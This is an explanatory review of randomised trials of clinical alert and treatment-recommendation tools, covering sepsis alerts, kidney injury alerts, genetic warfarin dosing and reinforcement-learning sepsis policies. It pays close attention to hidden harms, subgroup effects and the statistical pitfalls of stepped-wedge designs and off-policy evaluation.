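The largest randomised test of a sepsis alert, SCREEN, took place in five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. It used the qSOFA score rather than machine learning. A computer gave one point each for a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, at least 22 breaths a minute, and reduced alertness. Two points within 12 hours triggered an alert to the patient's nurse, the nurse in charge of the ward and the doctor, who had to record whether the patient seemed to have sepsis.

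The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward gets the intervention, but at a randomly chosen time. The researchers divided 45 wards into nine groups of five. For the first two months, the software ran on every ward without showing its alerts. The alerts then became visible on one more group of wards at each step, until all 45 wards had them. Researchers can compare wards that have the alerts with wards still waiting for them, and each ward before and after its alerts began.

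This design suits a hospital group that plans to introduce a tool everywhere, but it makes the effect of the alerts hard to separate from changes over time. Under the original schedule, nearly four fifths of the ward-time with visible alerts fell in the second half of the trial. The COVID-19 pandemic began early in the trial, and 11.8% of patients in the alert group had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others.

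Critical Care Reviews, which appraises intensive-care research, reports results for 60,055 patients. By day 90, 937 of 29,442 patients in the alert group (3.2%) and 961 of 30,613 in the comparison group (3.1%) had died in hospital. After adjustment for time and differences between wards, the alerts reduced the risk of death by 15% (95% interval 7% to 23%), or about one death prevented for every 206 patients screened.

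Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* argues that a benefit this small should not change hospital practice and that the journal gave too little emphasis to the unadjusted result. But in a stepped-wedge trial, unadjusted death rates can be similar even when the benefit is real, as this invented example shows.

| | Deaths without alerts | Deaths with alerts |
|---|---|---|
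| First year | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 24 of 1,000 (2.4%) |
| Second year | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 120 of 3,000 (4%) |
| Both years | 140 of 4,000 (3.5%) | 144 of 4,000 (3.6%) |

The alerts cut mortality by a fifth in each year, but the totals don't show this because most patients with alerts arrived in the second year, when the risk of death was higher.

SCREEN's result therefore depends heavily on whether the researchers adjusted correctly for time and the pandemic. Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues set out the main analysis before the trial ended, in *Statistical analysis plan for the Stepped-wedge Cluster Randomized trial*. It accounted for the hospital, the ward, the period and whether the ward was treating COVID-19 patients. They left adjustment for age and other illnesses to a secondary analysis.

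The trial also counted patients who left hospital before day 90 as alive, so it would miss any deaths at home. On the wards with visible alerts, managers tracked how quickly staff answered the alerts and discussed the figures with them, so a hospital that installed only the alert might see a smaller effect.

### SCREEN's other outcomes

The researchers measured 11 secondary outcomes. The table gives adjusted ratios, which compare risks for deaths and vasopressors, odds for the other events, and average numbers of days for the last three rows.

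| Outcome | With alerts | Without alerts | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital by day 90 (main outcome) | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77–0.93) |
| Vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 (0.78–0.94) |
| New multidrug-resistant organism | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 (0.78–0.99) |
| Mechanical ventilation | 2.8% | 2.3% | 0.93 (0.84–1.03) |
| Rapid response team call | 4.8% | 4.3% | 0.96 (0.89–1.04) |
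| Admission to intensive care | 6.0% | 5.1% | 1.03 (0.94–1.13) |
| New kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11–1.31) |
| "Code blue" emergency call | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02–1.50) |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03–1.65) |
| Length of stay | median 3.7 days | median 3.9 days | 0.90 (0.89–0.93) |
| Days out of intensive care, up to day 90 | mean 86.9 | mean 87.0 | 1.005 (1.002–1.008) |
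| Days without antibiotics, up to day 90 | mean 83.8 | mean 83.9 | 1.004 (1.001–1.006) |

Three outcomes were significantly worse with the alerts. Applying the adjusted ratios to the comparison group's rates gives about five fewer hospital deaths per 1,000 patients, but seven more patients starting kidney replacement therapy and one or two more with each of the other two outcomes. These figures are all measured group averages and depend on the same adjustments for time.

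Some of the additional kidney treatment might result from saving lives, because patients who survive sepsis may live long enough to need dialysis. But about five more patients per 1,000 survived and seven more started kidney treatment, so survival could not explain the whole increase even if every additional survivor needed it. *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality* lists the kidney treatment and *C. difficile* infections as possible unintended effects, perhaps of changes in antibiotic use. It also suggests that the increase in code blue calls might not reflect a real rise in cardiac arrests.

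Patients who met the alert criteria did receive more intensive treatment when alerts were visible. The software also ran on the comparison wards with its alerts hidden, so the researchers could identify patients there who would have triggered one. Of the patients who met the criteria, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when alerts were visible, compared with 6.8% when they were hidden. During their ward stay, 80.8% started a new antibiotic with visible alerts and 72.2% without. These comparisons are less reliable than the main one because 14.6% of patients in the alert group met the criteria, compared with 17.6% in the comparison group, so the two sets of patients may have differed.

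The small gain in days without antibiotics does not rule this out, because the measure counted anyone who died as having none. Preventing one death per 206 patients would by itself add about 0.4 antibiotic-free days per patient, and the measured gain was about 0.3. Patients who would have survived with or without the alert may therefore have taken at least as many antibiotics as before. The fall in resistant organisms is harder to reconcile with widespread overtreatment.

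Some patients in the comparison group were exposed to the alerts too, usually because they moved to another ward or their own ward began using the alerts during their stay. Nurses acknowledged alerts for 12% of the comparison patients who met the criteria. This exposure would tend to make both the benefits and the harms look smaller than they were.

### Other randomised trials

Before SCREEN, the randomised evidence was limited. *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) pooled seven trials covering 3,409 patients with sepsis. Its search ended in June 2024, before SCREEN's results came out. The odds of death were 16% lower with alerts, but the 95% interval ran from 40% lower to 18% higher. Patients got antibiotics about five minutes sooner on average, a difference that could also be due to chance.

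*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis, found that electronic alerts were associated with a 22% lower risk of death. The pooled estimate from the randomised trials is close to this and almost matches SCREEN's. Those trials were too small to show whether alerts save lives, so their lack of a significant result is weak evidence that alerts don't work.

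An early trial of 142 patients compared a machine-learning alert with a simpler electronic one. Arabi and colleagues report that hospital mortality was 12.4 percentage points lower with the machine-learning alert. With so few patients, a few more or fewer deaths in either group would change that figure substantially.

Later trials of machine-learning alerts have mostly measured how quickly patients are treated. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes one trial of 574 patients with sepsis at a Thai hospital. The alert raised the share who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46. The review also covers a trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, which combined the Epic Sepsis Model's warning with a message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours,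 and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, instead of 22.5. The pharmacist may have contributed to part of that gain.

*Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) tested a machine-learning alert in four children's emergency departments, again with a stepped-wedge design. The aim was to treat more children before they went into shock. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports that early treatment rates were 39.0% and 38.9% in the two groups, and that the alert had no material effect on shock or time to antibiotics.

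A 2026 trial used a language model to check whether doctors had completed the recommended sepsis treatment and to give them feedback. Clinical Trials Arena reports that the trial included 66 physicians and 301 patients. The largest difference was in fluids. The 30-millilitre-per-kilogram dose was incomplete for 1.7% of patients in the feedback group and 13.2% of the others, although better record-keeping may explain part of this. Deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. Some doctors may withhold the full dose because a patient has heart or kidney failure, so a higher completion rate is not always an improvement.

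### Alerted patients without sepsis

The Thai trial, the trial with pharmacists and the meta-analysis by Ein Alshaeba and colleagues analysed only patients with sepsis. SCREEN counted everyone on the wards, which is why it could detect additional *C. difficile* infections and kidney treatment. But its analysis plan did not include a separate comparison of alerted patients without sepsis, so it is unknown how many of the additional complications occurred in them.

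The following invented figures for 1,000 alerted patients show what this can hide. They roughly follow the assumptions in SCREEN's plan that half of alerted patients have sepsis and that 90% of the deaths occur in that half.

| | Deaths without alerts | Deaths with alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 500 patients with sepsis | 75 (15%) | 60 (12%) |
| 500 patients without sepsis | 10 (2%) | 15 (3%) |
| All 1,000 | 85 (8.5%) | 75 (7.5%) |

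A study that followed only patients with sepsis would report 15 fewer deaths, and one that followed everyone would correctly report ten fewer, but neither would show that mortality had risen by half among patients without sepsis. In their sample size calculation, the SCREEN researchers assumed that the alerts would have no effect on deaths in this group.

Their plan did include a comparison of patients with no documented infection, but many of those patients would never have triggered an alert. If one in ten triggered an alert, and mortality among those patients rose from 2% to 3%, mortality in the whole group would rise by only 0.1 percentage points. If half of SCREEN's alerted patients had no sepsis, even a comparison limited to that half would have had at most a 60% chance of detecting the rise from 2% to 3%.

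Sorting patients by diagnosis afterwards creates another problem, because an alert can affect the diagnosis. In SCREEN, 60.3% of alerted patients had blood cultures when alerts were visible, compared with 49.9% when they were hidden. More testing and treatment can lead hospitals to record more sepsis, which changes the mix of patients in the group without sepsis. Researchers could avoid this by sorting patients using only information from before the alert, such as whether a doctor already suspected infection.

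Trials can also randomise everyone who meets the alert criteria, whatever the eventual diagnosis. Columbia University's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients* describes a completed trial that did this with 25,668 emergency patients, testing alerts to nurses, to prescribing clinicians and to both. Because patients did not need a sepsis diagnosis to be included, the results should include harm to patients who were wrongly flagged as well as benefit to those with sepsis.

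## Randomised trials of kidney injury alerts

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. About 15% of hospital patients have it, often without symptoms, and they are much more likely to die in hospital than other patients. Doctors detect it by measuring creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys stop clearing it. Doctors often overlook a rise in creatinine, so many American health systems and the NHS use software that alerts them to it. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports ELAIA-1, a trial of such an alert at six hospitals. On average the alert made no difference to patients, but at two of the hospitals more patients died with it than without it.

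The alert appeared only after a patient's creatinine had risen enough to meet the definition of kidney injury, so it detected the condition rather than forecasting it. The result still matters for prediction tools, because both kinds of alert affect patients only through how clinicians respond. The kidney alert was also far more accurate than a typical forecast. Most sepsis alerts are false, but only 11 of the 6,030 patients in ELAIA-1 turned out not to have kidney injury, all because of laboratory errors. False alarms therefore cannot explain the additional deaths, and a forecasting model that made no mistakes could still have the same effect.

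### The alert and its average effect

The trial ran from March 2018 to December 2019 in Connecticut and Rhode Island. Whenever a clinician opened a patient's record, the software checked whether creatinine had risen by at least 0.3 milligrams per decilitre within 48 hours, or to 1.5 times its lowest value in the past week. If so, it enrolled the patient and randomly assigned them to a visible alert or a silent one.

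The visible alert appeared for anyone who could enter orders for the patient, including doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. It reappeared each time they opened the record while the kidney injury lasted. Clicking to agree or disagree with the diagnosis stopped it for 48 hours. The alert offered to add kidney injury to the patient's problem list and linked to a menu of blood tests, urine tests and scans. The researchers left intravenous fluids off the menu because they wanted to include only orders with minimal risk.

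Clinicians noticed the alerts but changed their care only slightly. Within a day, 38.4% of patients with visible alerts had an order for a fluid drip, compared with 34.8% of patients without them, and 17.0% had a urine test, compared with 14.9%. About 24% of each group saw a kidney specialist.

The main outcome was worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days. It occurred in 653 of 3,059 patients with visible alerts (21.3%) and 622 of 2,971 with silent ones (20.9%), a difference chance could easily explain.

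### Deaths at teaching and non-teaching hospitals

The trial included four teaching hospitals and two non-teaching hospitals. Wilson and colleagues report the deaths for the whole trial and for the non-teaching hospitals, and subtracting the second figure from the first gives the deaths at the teaching hospitals.

| Hospitals | Deaths with alerts | Deaths without alerts | Relative risk (95% interval) |
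|---|---|---|---|
| Two non-teaching | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) | 1.82 (1.22–2.72) |
| Four teaching | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) | 0.89 (0.74–1.06) |
| All six | 272 of 3,059 (8.9%) | 265 of 2,971 (8.9%) | 1.00 |

If patients with alerts had died at the same rate as patients without alerts in the same type of hospital, about 32 of them would have died at the non-teaching hospitals and 241 at the teaching hospitals. About 27 more than this died at the non-teaching hospitals and 28 fewer at the teaching hospitals, so the differences almost cancelled out. The evidence is stronger for the increase than for the decrease, which could easily be due to chance.

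The alert's effect on the combined main outcome was similar whatever a patient's age, sex, race or baseline creatinine, and whether or not the patient was in intensive care. This does not rule out differences in deaths alone. But Wilson and colleagues also found that patients' characteristics did not explain the differences between hospitals. A health system that checked its alert only for fairness between demographic groups would probably have missed the problem.

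### Consent and safety reviews

Two ethics boards let the researchers enrol patients without asking for consent. The boards considered the alert unlikely to affect anyone's welfare, and asking for consent would have revealed to patients in the comparison group that they had a kidney injury.

An independent safety board reviewed the data four times during the trial, but never separately by hospital. Its guideline was to stop the trial if the P value for harm was 0.005 or less, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in no more than one in 200 trials. The board was unlikely to detect the harm from the combined figures, because the two groups ended the trial with the same death rate.

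A separate review of the non-teaching hospitals might not have stopped the trial either. The P value for deaths was 0.003 with all 765 of their patients, and would have been about 0.03 with half as many patients and the same death rates. That would have been a reason to look more closely but would not have met the guideline for stopping.

### The search for a cause

Wilson and colleagues first suspected that the alerts had led doctors to give too much fluid. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. If fluids had caused the additional deaths, the difference in deaths between the groups should have shrunk once the analysis accounted for who received fluids.

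In *A Trial of a “Kidney Action Team” for Hospitalized Patients*, Wilson reports that the risk of death at non-teaching hospitals was 1.58 times as high with alerts as without them, after adjustment for differences between patients. The figure stayed between 1.51 and 1.61 after accounting for fluids, oxygen levels, breathing rate, diuretics, specialist consultations or the number of other alerts. None of these factors explained more than 3% of the effect.

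The analysis included only 92 deaths and measured total fluid over just 24 hours. A trial in Nanjing gives further reason to doubt that fluids were the main cause. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports that alerts raised the share of patients given new intravenous fluids from 61.8% to 82.6%, a much larger change than in ELAIA-1. Within 28 days, 35.6% of patients with alerts and 34.0% of those without had died, a difference that could be due to chance. But the Nanjing patients were much sicker, and the trial took place in a teaching hospital.

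Wilson and colleagues also suggest that alerts may distract clinicians from more important care. This could explain a difference between the trial's two groups only if an alert distracted clinicians from other care for the same patient. The same clinicians treated patients with visible and silent alerts, so a pop-up that drew attention away from other patients would have affected both groups about equally, and the harm would not have shown up in the comparison.

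There are two other possible explanations. Alerts may lead doctors to act when no action is needed, perhaps for fear of being sued, and large teaching hospitals may have more safeguards against mistakes such as wrong drug doses. The trial provides no direct evidence for either explanation.

The pattern of outcomes is also puzzling. At the non-teaching hospitals, about 29 more patients with alerts had the main outcome, and deaths account for 26 of them. If the alerts had led to treatment that damaged the kidneys, more patients should also have needed dialysis or had worsening kidney injury. Either the alerts caused harm in some other way or part of the difference was chance.

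### Chance or harm

The researchers decided in May 2018 to test whether the alert's effect differed between hospitals. The trial had already started, but alerts had not yet begun at any of the hospitals where they later found harm, and they say that no data prompted the decision. For deaths, the test gave a borderline P value of 0.05.

The researchers divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. The alert's effect on deaths differed between the two types (P = 0.001), but this P value overstates the evidence because six hospitals can be divided into two groups in 31 ways. Testing all 31 could produce a P value this low by chance for at least one division in up to about 3% of trials. Allowing for the other outcomes the researchers examined would raise that percentage.

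The true increase in deaths is probably smaller than it looks. With about 380 patients in each group, the difference in death rates had to exceed about 4 percentage points to be statistically significant, so any significant result was bound to look large. Patients with alerts at the non-teaching hospitals also seem to have been somewhat sicker at the start, since adjusting for their condition reduced the relative risk from 1.82 to 1.58 (95% interval 1.08 to 2.31). On that estimate, the alerts raised the death rate by about 5 percentage points instead of 7, caused about 19 deaths instead of 27, and harmed at least about 5% of patients.

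Past death rates are a reason to take the result seriously. Two years before the trial, 8.6% of patients with kidney injury at the non-teaching hospitals died within 14 days, the same as in the trial's comparison group. An unusually low death rate in the comparison group therefore does not explain the gap, although chance may have raised the death rate among patients with alerts.

The way the trial counted deaths seems unlikely to have created a false difference. The researchers assumed that patients who left hospital before day 14 were still alive. If alerts had led dying patients to stay in hospital instead of going to a hospice, the trial would have recorded more deaths in the alert group. But discharges to hospices did not differ significantly between the groups, even at the non-teaching hospitals.

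The harm ELAIA-1 found among patients at non-teaching hospitals is more likely real than not, though its size is uncertain. The evidence that teaching status matters is much weaker. One hospital had 554 of the 765 non-teaching patients, so the result may largely reflect something particular to that hospital. Wilson and colleagues call their findings "hypothesis generating" and say it is too early to attribute the harm to the lack of teaching. Elsewhere in the paper, they are less cautious and state that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect".

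A hospital can decide whether to use the alert without settling this question, because the trial found no average benefit that could justify a possible increase in deaths. Wilson and colleagues recommend against alerts that only inform doctors of kidney injury.

### Other trials of kidney alerts

Wilson and colleagues had published an earlier trial in *The Lancet* in 2015, run at a hospital that did not take part in ELAIA-1. Within 14 days, 7.7% of patients with alerts and 7.1% of those without had died. The ELAIA-1 paper cites this as a further sign of possible harm, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in more than half of such trials (P = 0.58). Because the trial took place at only one hospital, it could not show whether the effect varied between hospitals. Researchers did later use its data to predict which patients would benefit from alerts.

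The Nanjing trial also took place in a single hospital. The alert went to doctors' phones with general treatment advice and changed care substantially. The share of patients who took anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can damage the kidneys, fell from 11.0% to 5.0% within three days. Kidney function and survival did not improve. Dialysis was more common with alerts among patients in surgical intensive care and those whose kidneys had worked well beforehand. However, the researchers chose these comparisons afterwards and did not correct for making many of them.

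*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies, including ELAIA-1, with 41,837 patients in total. The risk of death was 4% lower with alerts, but the 95% interval ran from 11% lower to 3% higher. Kidney injury worsened less often with alerts, while dialysis was 16% more common, though the researchers rated the evidence for this increase as very uncertain. The increase could mean that alerts led to unnecessary treatment or that doctors recognised more patients who needed dialysis.

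Chen and colleagues compared randomised and non-randomised studies, and alerts with and without treatment advice, but did not report results by type of hospital. They included ELAIA-1 as a single trial with nearly identical death rates in its two groups, so its possible harm at two hospitals has no visible effect on the pooled result.

### A second trial without the non-teaching hospitals

ELAIA-2 came closest to repeating the comparison between hospitals. In that trial, reported in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023) tested a more specific alert for patients with kidney injury who were taking anti-inflammatory painkillers, some blood pressure drugs, or proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid. The alert named the drug and linked to the screen where a doctor could stop it.

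Because of the possible harm in ELAIA-1, the researchers planned one interim safety analysis for the four teaching hospitals and another for the two non-teaching hospitals. The first analysis showed no sign of harm. The ethics board still refused to let the trial expand to the non-teaching hospitals, so all 5,060 patients came from the teaching hospitals. The decision protected patients at the other two hospitals from a possible risk, but it kept the researchers from learning whether the risk was real. Many other hospitals use kidney alerts as part of ordinary care.

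Within a day, doctors stopped at least one of the drugs for 61.1% of patients with alerts and 55.9% of those without. Kidney injury worsened, or the patient needed dialysis or died, in 23.1% of the alert group and 25.3% of the comparison group. This difference could be due to chance, as could the difference in deaths (10.0% and 11.2%).

Patients taking proton pump inhibitors did better with alerts. The main outcome occurred in 27% of them, compared with 31% without alerts. The researchers had planned this comparison, but they estimate that stopping the drug explains only about a tenth of the benefit. The rest may come from other changes in care, or the benefit may be partly chance.

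The alert's effect on the main outcome also differed between the four hospitals (P = 0.03). All four were teaching hospitals, so teaching status cannot explain the difference. This is another reason not to assume that teaching status explains the result of ELAIA-1, or that an alert that works well at one teaching hospital will work well at another.

### From pop-ups to specialist advice

Wilson argues that an alert cannot work if the doctor already knows about the problem, doesn't care about it, has no specific action to take, or takes an action that makes no difference. He thinks the last two are the main obstacles with kidney injury. This could explain why alerts do not help on average, though not why they would increase deaths.

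Two later trials gave doctors advice from specialists. Churpek, Fatima and colleagues (2026), in *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, used their risk model, ESTOP-AKI, to identify patients at the University of Chicago who were likely to develop kidney injury but did not yet have it. The trial enrolled 180 of these patients, all with written consent. A kidney specialist saw half of them, chosen at random, and spoke to their doctors within six hours.

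The early consultations did not prevent kidney injury, which developed in 42% of the patients who had one and 36% of the others. Eight patients died in the first group and six in the second. In a trial this small, both differences could easily be due to chance. The researchers set a low threshold to enrol enough people, and only 16 patients were in the model's high-risk category. The trial took place at one hospital, so it could not test for differences between hospitals.

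*Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, by Aklilu, Menez and colleagues, reports the KAT-AKI trial, which sent alerts to a doctor and a pharmacist instead of the patient's own clinicians. The two specialists reviewed each of 4,003 patients and wrote personalised recommendations, usually within an hour. The researchers then randomly assigned whether the patient's clinicians would see them. Because every patient had recommendations, the researchers could measure how much of what was advised clinicians would have done without seeing it.

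Clinicians carried out 33.8% of the recommendations they saw and 24.3% of those they did not see. Patients whose clinicians received the advice did no better than the others. The main outcome, again worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death, occurred in 19.8% of them and 18.4% of the others. Wilson gives the death rates as 9.6% and 9.2%. He also reports that his team has trained a neural network to predict which of 43 possible recommendations the specialists would make. Even if its predictions were perfect, the network would automate advice that did not improve outcomes in this trial.

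KAT-AKI could provide new evidence on differences between hospitals. Its seven sites included hospitals in New London, Connecticut, and Westerly, Rhode Island, which are probably the two non-teaching hospitals from ELAIA-1. The abstract gives results only for all seven sites together, but the anonymised patient records, released as *Data from* (2026), include each patient's hospital and whether they died within 14 days. Other researchers can therefore compare death rates with and without the advice at each site. A higher death rate with the advice at those two hospitals would suggest that something about their response to outside prompts puts patients at risk. If the rate were no higher, the pop-up alert could still be harmful, because a note from specialists is a different intervention.

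## Evaluations of systems that recommend a treatment

Kidney injury alerts leave the choice of treatment to clinicians, but other systems recommend a treatment, such as a drug or a dose. The clearest measurement of harm from such a system comes from a trial of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots.

### Genetic dosing of warfarin

Patients who take too little warfarin can develop clots, and those who take too much can bleed. Doctors check the dose with the INR (international normalised ratio), a measure of how slowly the blood clots, and usually aim for a value between 2 and 3. The dose that achieves this ranges from 1 to 20 milligrams a day, partly because of genetic differences, and finding it can take weeks or months. *A Pharmacogenetic versus a Clinical Algorithm for Warfarin Dosing* (Kimmel, French and colleagues, 2013) tested whether genetic information would help doctors get the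 dose right sooner.

The COAG trial enrolled 1,015 patients at 18 American centres. For the first five days, a formula set each patient's warfarin dose. The formula used clinical facts such as age, body size, race and other drugs in one randomly assigned group, and also used three variants in two genes in the other. Neither patients nor doctors knew the dose during the first four weeks. The main outcome was the share of time from day 4 or 5 to day 28 that a patient's INR was in the target range.

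| Patients | Time in range, genetic formula | Time in range, clinical formula | Adjusted difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (255) | 35.2% | 43.5% | −8.3 (−15.0 to −2.0) |
| All others (700) | 48.8% | 46.1% | +2.8 (−1.0 to +6.6) |
| Everyone (955) | 45.2% | 45.4% | −0.2 (−3.4 to +3.1) |

Black patients lost about two days in range out of 24. They made up 27% of the patients analysed, so their loss almost exactly cancelled the possible gain among the others (0.27 × −8.3 + 0.73 × 2.8 = −0.2).

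This evidence is stronger than the kidney alert trial's evidence about non-teaching hospitals, because Kimmel and colleagues planned the comparison by race in advance and randomised Black patients and others separately. Earlier studies had also led them to expect a difference. The effect of the genetic formula differed between the two groups (P = 0.003), though Kimmel and colleagues still allow that this difference could be due to chance.

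Black patients dosed with the genetic formula had INRs above the range more often than those dosed with the clinical one, which raises the risk of bleeding. Among all patients, 4 had major bleeding with the genetic formula and 10 with the clinical one, but the trial was too small to compare bleeding rates reliably. It therefore measured poorer control of clotting in Black patients, and harm to their health is only inferred from that.

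### The missing variants

One of the two genes, CYP2C9, codes for an enzyme that breaks down warfarin. People with certain variants break the drug down slowly and need less of it. COAG tested for variants 2 and 3, the common ones in people of European ancestry. *Clinical Pharmacogenetics Implementation Consortium (CPIC) Guideline for Pharmacogenetics-Guided Warfarin Dosing* (Johnson, Caudle and colleagues, 2017) reports that variants 5, 6, 8 and 11 occur almost exclusively in people of African ancestry. Another variant nearby, rs12777823, also lowers the dose that African Americans need. COAG tested for none of these five variants, although between 45% and 50% of people who report African ancestry carry at least one.

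Suppose the genetic formula recommends 6 milligrams a day for a patient who carries variant 8. Current guidance would reduce that by 15% to 30%, to between 4.2 and 5.1 milligrams. The formula makes no reduction because the test did not cover the variant. *Beyond Mean Absolute Error* (Barmandah, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the standard genetic formula overestimated the dose for carriers by a median of 2.2 milligrams a day. Adding the missing variants removed almost all the error.

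The clinical formula also ignores these variants, so leaving them out does not fully explain why the genetic formula did worse for Black patients. A likely reason is that the genetic formula treats a patient with no detected variant as someone who breaks warfarin down normally, while the clinical formula gives a dose closer to the average. In COAG, the clinical formula came within 1 milligram of the eventual stable dose for 48% of Black patients, and the genetic formula did so for 38%. Among other patients, the figures were 39% for the clinical formula and 57% for the genetic formula. Kimmel and colleagues found that the genetic formula was as accurate overall as they had expected from earlier studies.

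### Why other trials found a benefit

The European trial EU-PACT, published at the same time as COAG, reached the opposite conclusion. *Pharmacogenetics in the Treatment of Cardiovascular Diseases* reports that, of the trial's 455 patients, those given genetic dosing spent 67.4% of their time in range, compared with 60.3% for the rest. The American College of Cardiology's *European Pharmacogenetics of Anticoagulant Therapy–Warfarin* (2014) notes that nearly 99% of the patients were white.

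Race cannot explain the whole difference between the trials, because even COAG's other patients gained only 2.8 points. The comparison groups also differed. EU-PACT compared genetic dosing with a fixed starting regimen, so its 7-point gain includes any benefit of calculating the dose from clinical facts.

GIFT, a later trial in patients having hip or knee replacements, also compared genetic dosing with a clinical formula, as COAG had. *Ethnic Diversity and Warfarin Pharmacogenomics* reports that genetic dosing raised time in range by 3.4 points in GIFT, and that 6% of the patients were Black. Like COAG, GIFT did not test for the African variants. If 6% of COAG's patients had been Black, with the same effect in each group, genetic dosing would have raised the trial's average time in range by about 2 points (0.94 × 2.8 − 0.06 × 8.3). Black patients would still have lost 8.3 points, but the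 trial would have included too few of them to detect the loss.

### What dosing guidance now recommends

CPIC, a research network that writes guidance on using genetic test results, responded to COAG by recommending dosing rules that differ by ancestry. If a laboratory has tested a patient of African ancestry only for variants 2 and 3, doctors should ignore the result and base the dose on clinical facts. If it has also tested for variants 5, 6, 8 and 11, they can use the genetic formula and lower the dose for carriers of those variants. For patients of other ancestries, CPIC strongly recommends the genetic formula when test results are available. CPIC has listed no change to this advice since.

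Guidelines from cardiology and chest medicine societies do not recommend genetic testing before warfarin, according to *Being precise with anticoagulation to reduce adverse drug reactions*. Whether to test also matters less now, because many patients take newer drugs instead.

Barmandah and colleagues found that the main public dataset for building warfarin formulas still lacks the African variants. They trained a model on about 6,000 of its patients and calculated a range for each prediction that should contain the right dose 90% of the time. The ranges contained it 89.8% of the time overall, but less than 90% of the time in every group of patients recorded as Black or African American.

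### Learning sepsis treatment from past records

COAG could measure harm because it assigned the dosing formula at random. Researchers have mostly used past records to evaluate systems that recommend sepsis treatment, and in those records nobody followed the recommendations on purpose.

The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It uses reinforcement learning, a method for finding the series of actions that earns the largest total reward. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) explain its design in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They divided each patient's stay in intensive care into four-hour steps and sorted the patient's condition at each step into one of 750 states. Each of the 25 possible actions combined one of five fluid dose levels with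 one of five vasopressor dose levels. The reward depended on whether the patient was alive after 90 days.

The program estimated from the records how often each action led from one state to another. For each state, it then chose the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that the best available actions would follow. This can favour a treatment that does little for the next four hours but improves the chance of survival later. The resulting set of choices, called a policy, recommended more vasopressors and less fluid on average than doctors had given.

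Expectations for systems that recommend a treatment were high. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) cites an estimate that sepsis treatment models could cut mortality from about 13% to 5%.

### Estimating the effect of a policy nobody followed

Researchers call this kind of estimate off-policy evaluation. The AI Clinician's developers used a method called weighted importance sampling, which gives most weight to patients who happened to receive the treatment the policy recommends. Each patient's weight is

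w = the product over all decisions of π(a | s) / μ(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the chance that the learned policy takes action a in state s, and μ(a | s) is the chance that doctors took it. If R is a patient's outcome, the estimated average outcome under the policy is

Σ wR / Σ w.

Dividing by μ makes up for treatments that doctors rarely gave. If only one in ten similar patients received the recommended treatment, that patient represents all ten.

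Suppose 200 patients each need two treatment decisions. The policy recommends no drugs for the 100 who are mildly ill and a high dose of vasopressors for the 100 who are severely ill.

| | 100 mildly ill patients | 100 severely ill patients |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that doctors chose the recommended treatment at each decision | 80% | 10% |
| Patients who got it both times | 64 | 1 |
| Weight of each of those patients | 1 / (0.8 × 0.8) = 1.56 | 1 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 100 |
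| Total weight | 100 | 100 |

The other 135 patients have a weight of zero. Suppose 60 of the 64 mildly ill patients survived. Estimated survival under the policy is then 97% if the one severely ill patient also survived and 47% if that patient died. A standard measure of the information in weighted data, (Σ w)² / Σ w², is about 4, so these 200 records provide only about as much information as four equally weighted patients.

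There is also more than a one in three chance that no severely ill patient would have had the high dose both times. The estimate would then be 94%, based entirely on mildly ill patients.

Real stays involve many more decisions, about 14 on average in the AI Clinician's data. If doctors had chosen the recommended action half the time at each step, about one in 16,000 stays of that length would have matched the policy throughout. Evaluators can use more of the records by assuming that the policy sometimes takes other actions, but then they are evaluating a slightly different policy.

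### The critics and the developers' reply

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) warned about such estimates in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, months before the AI Clinician appeared. Three of the AI Clinician's developers, including Komorowski, co-wrote the paper. The warnings concerned how researchers summarise a patient's history, how much the estimates vary by chance, and confounding, which occurs when something that influences treatment also influences the outcome.

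The records may not include what a doctor saw at the bedside, as in the TREWS study of sepsis alerts. If a doctor gives more vasopressors to a patient with cold, mottled skin and that patient dies, the larger dose looks harmful in the records.

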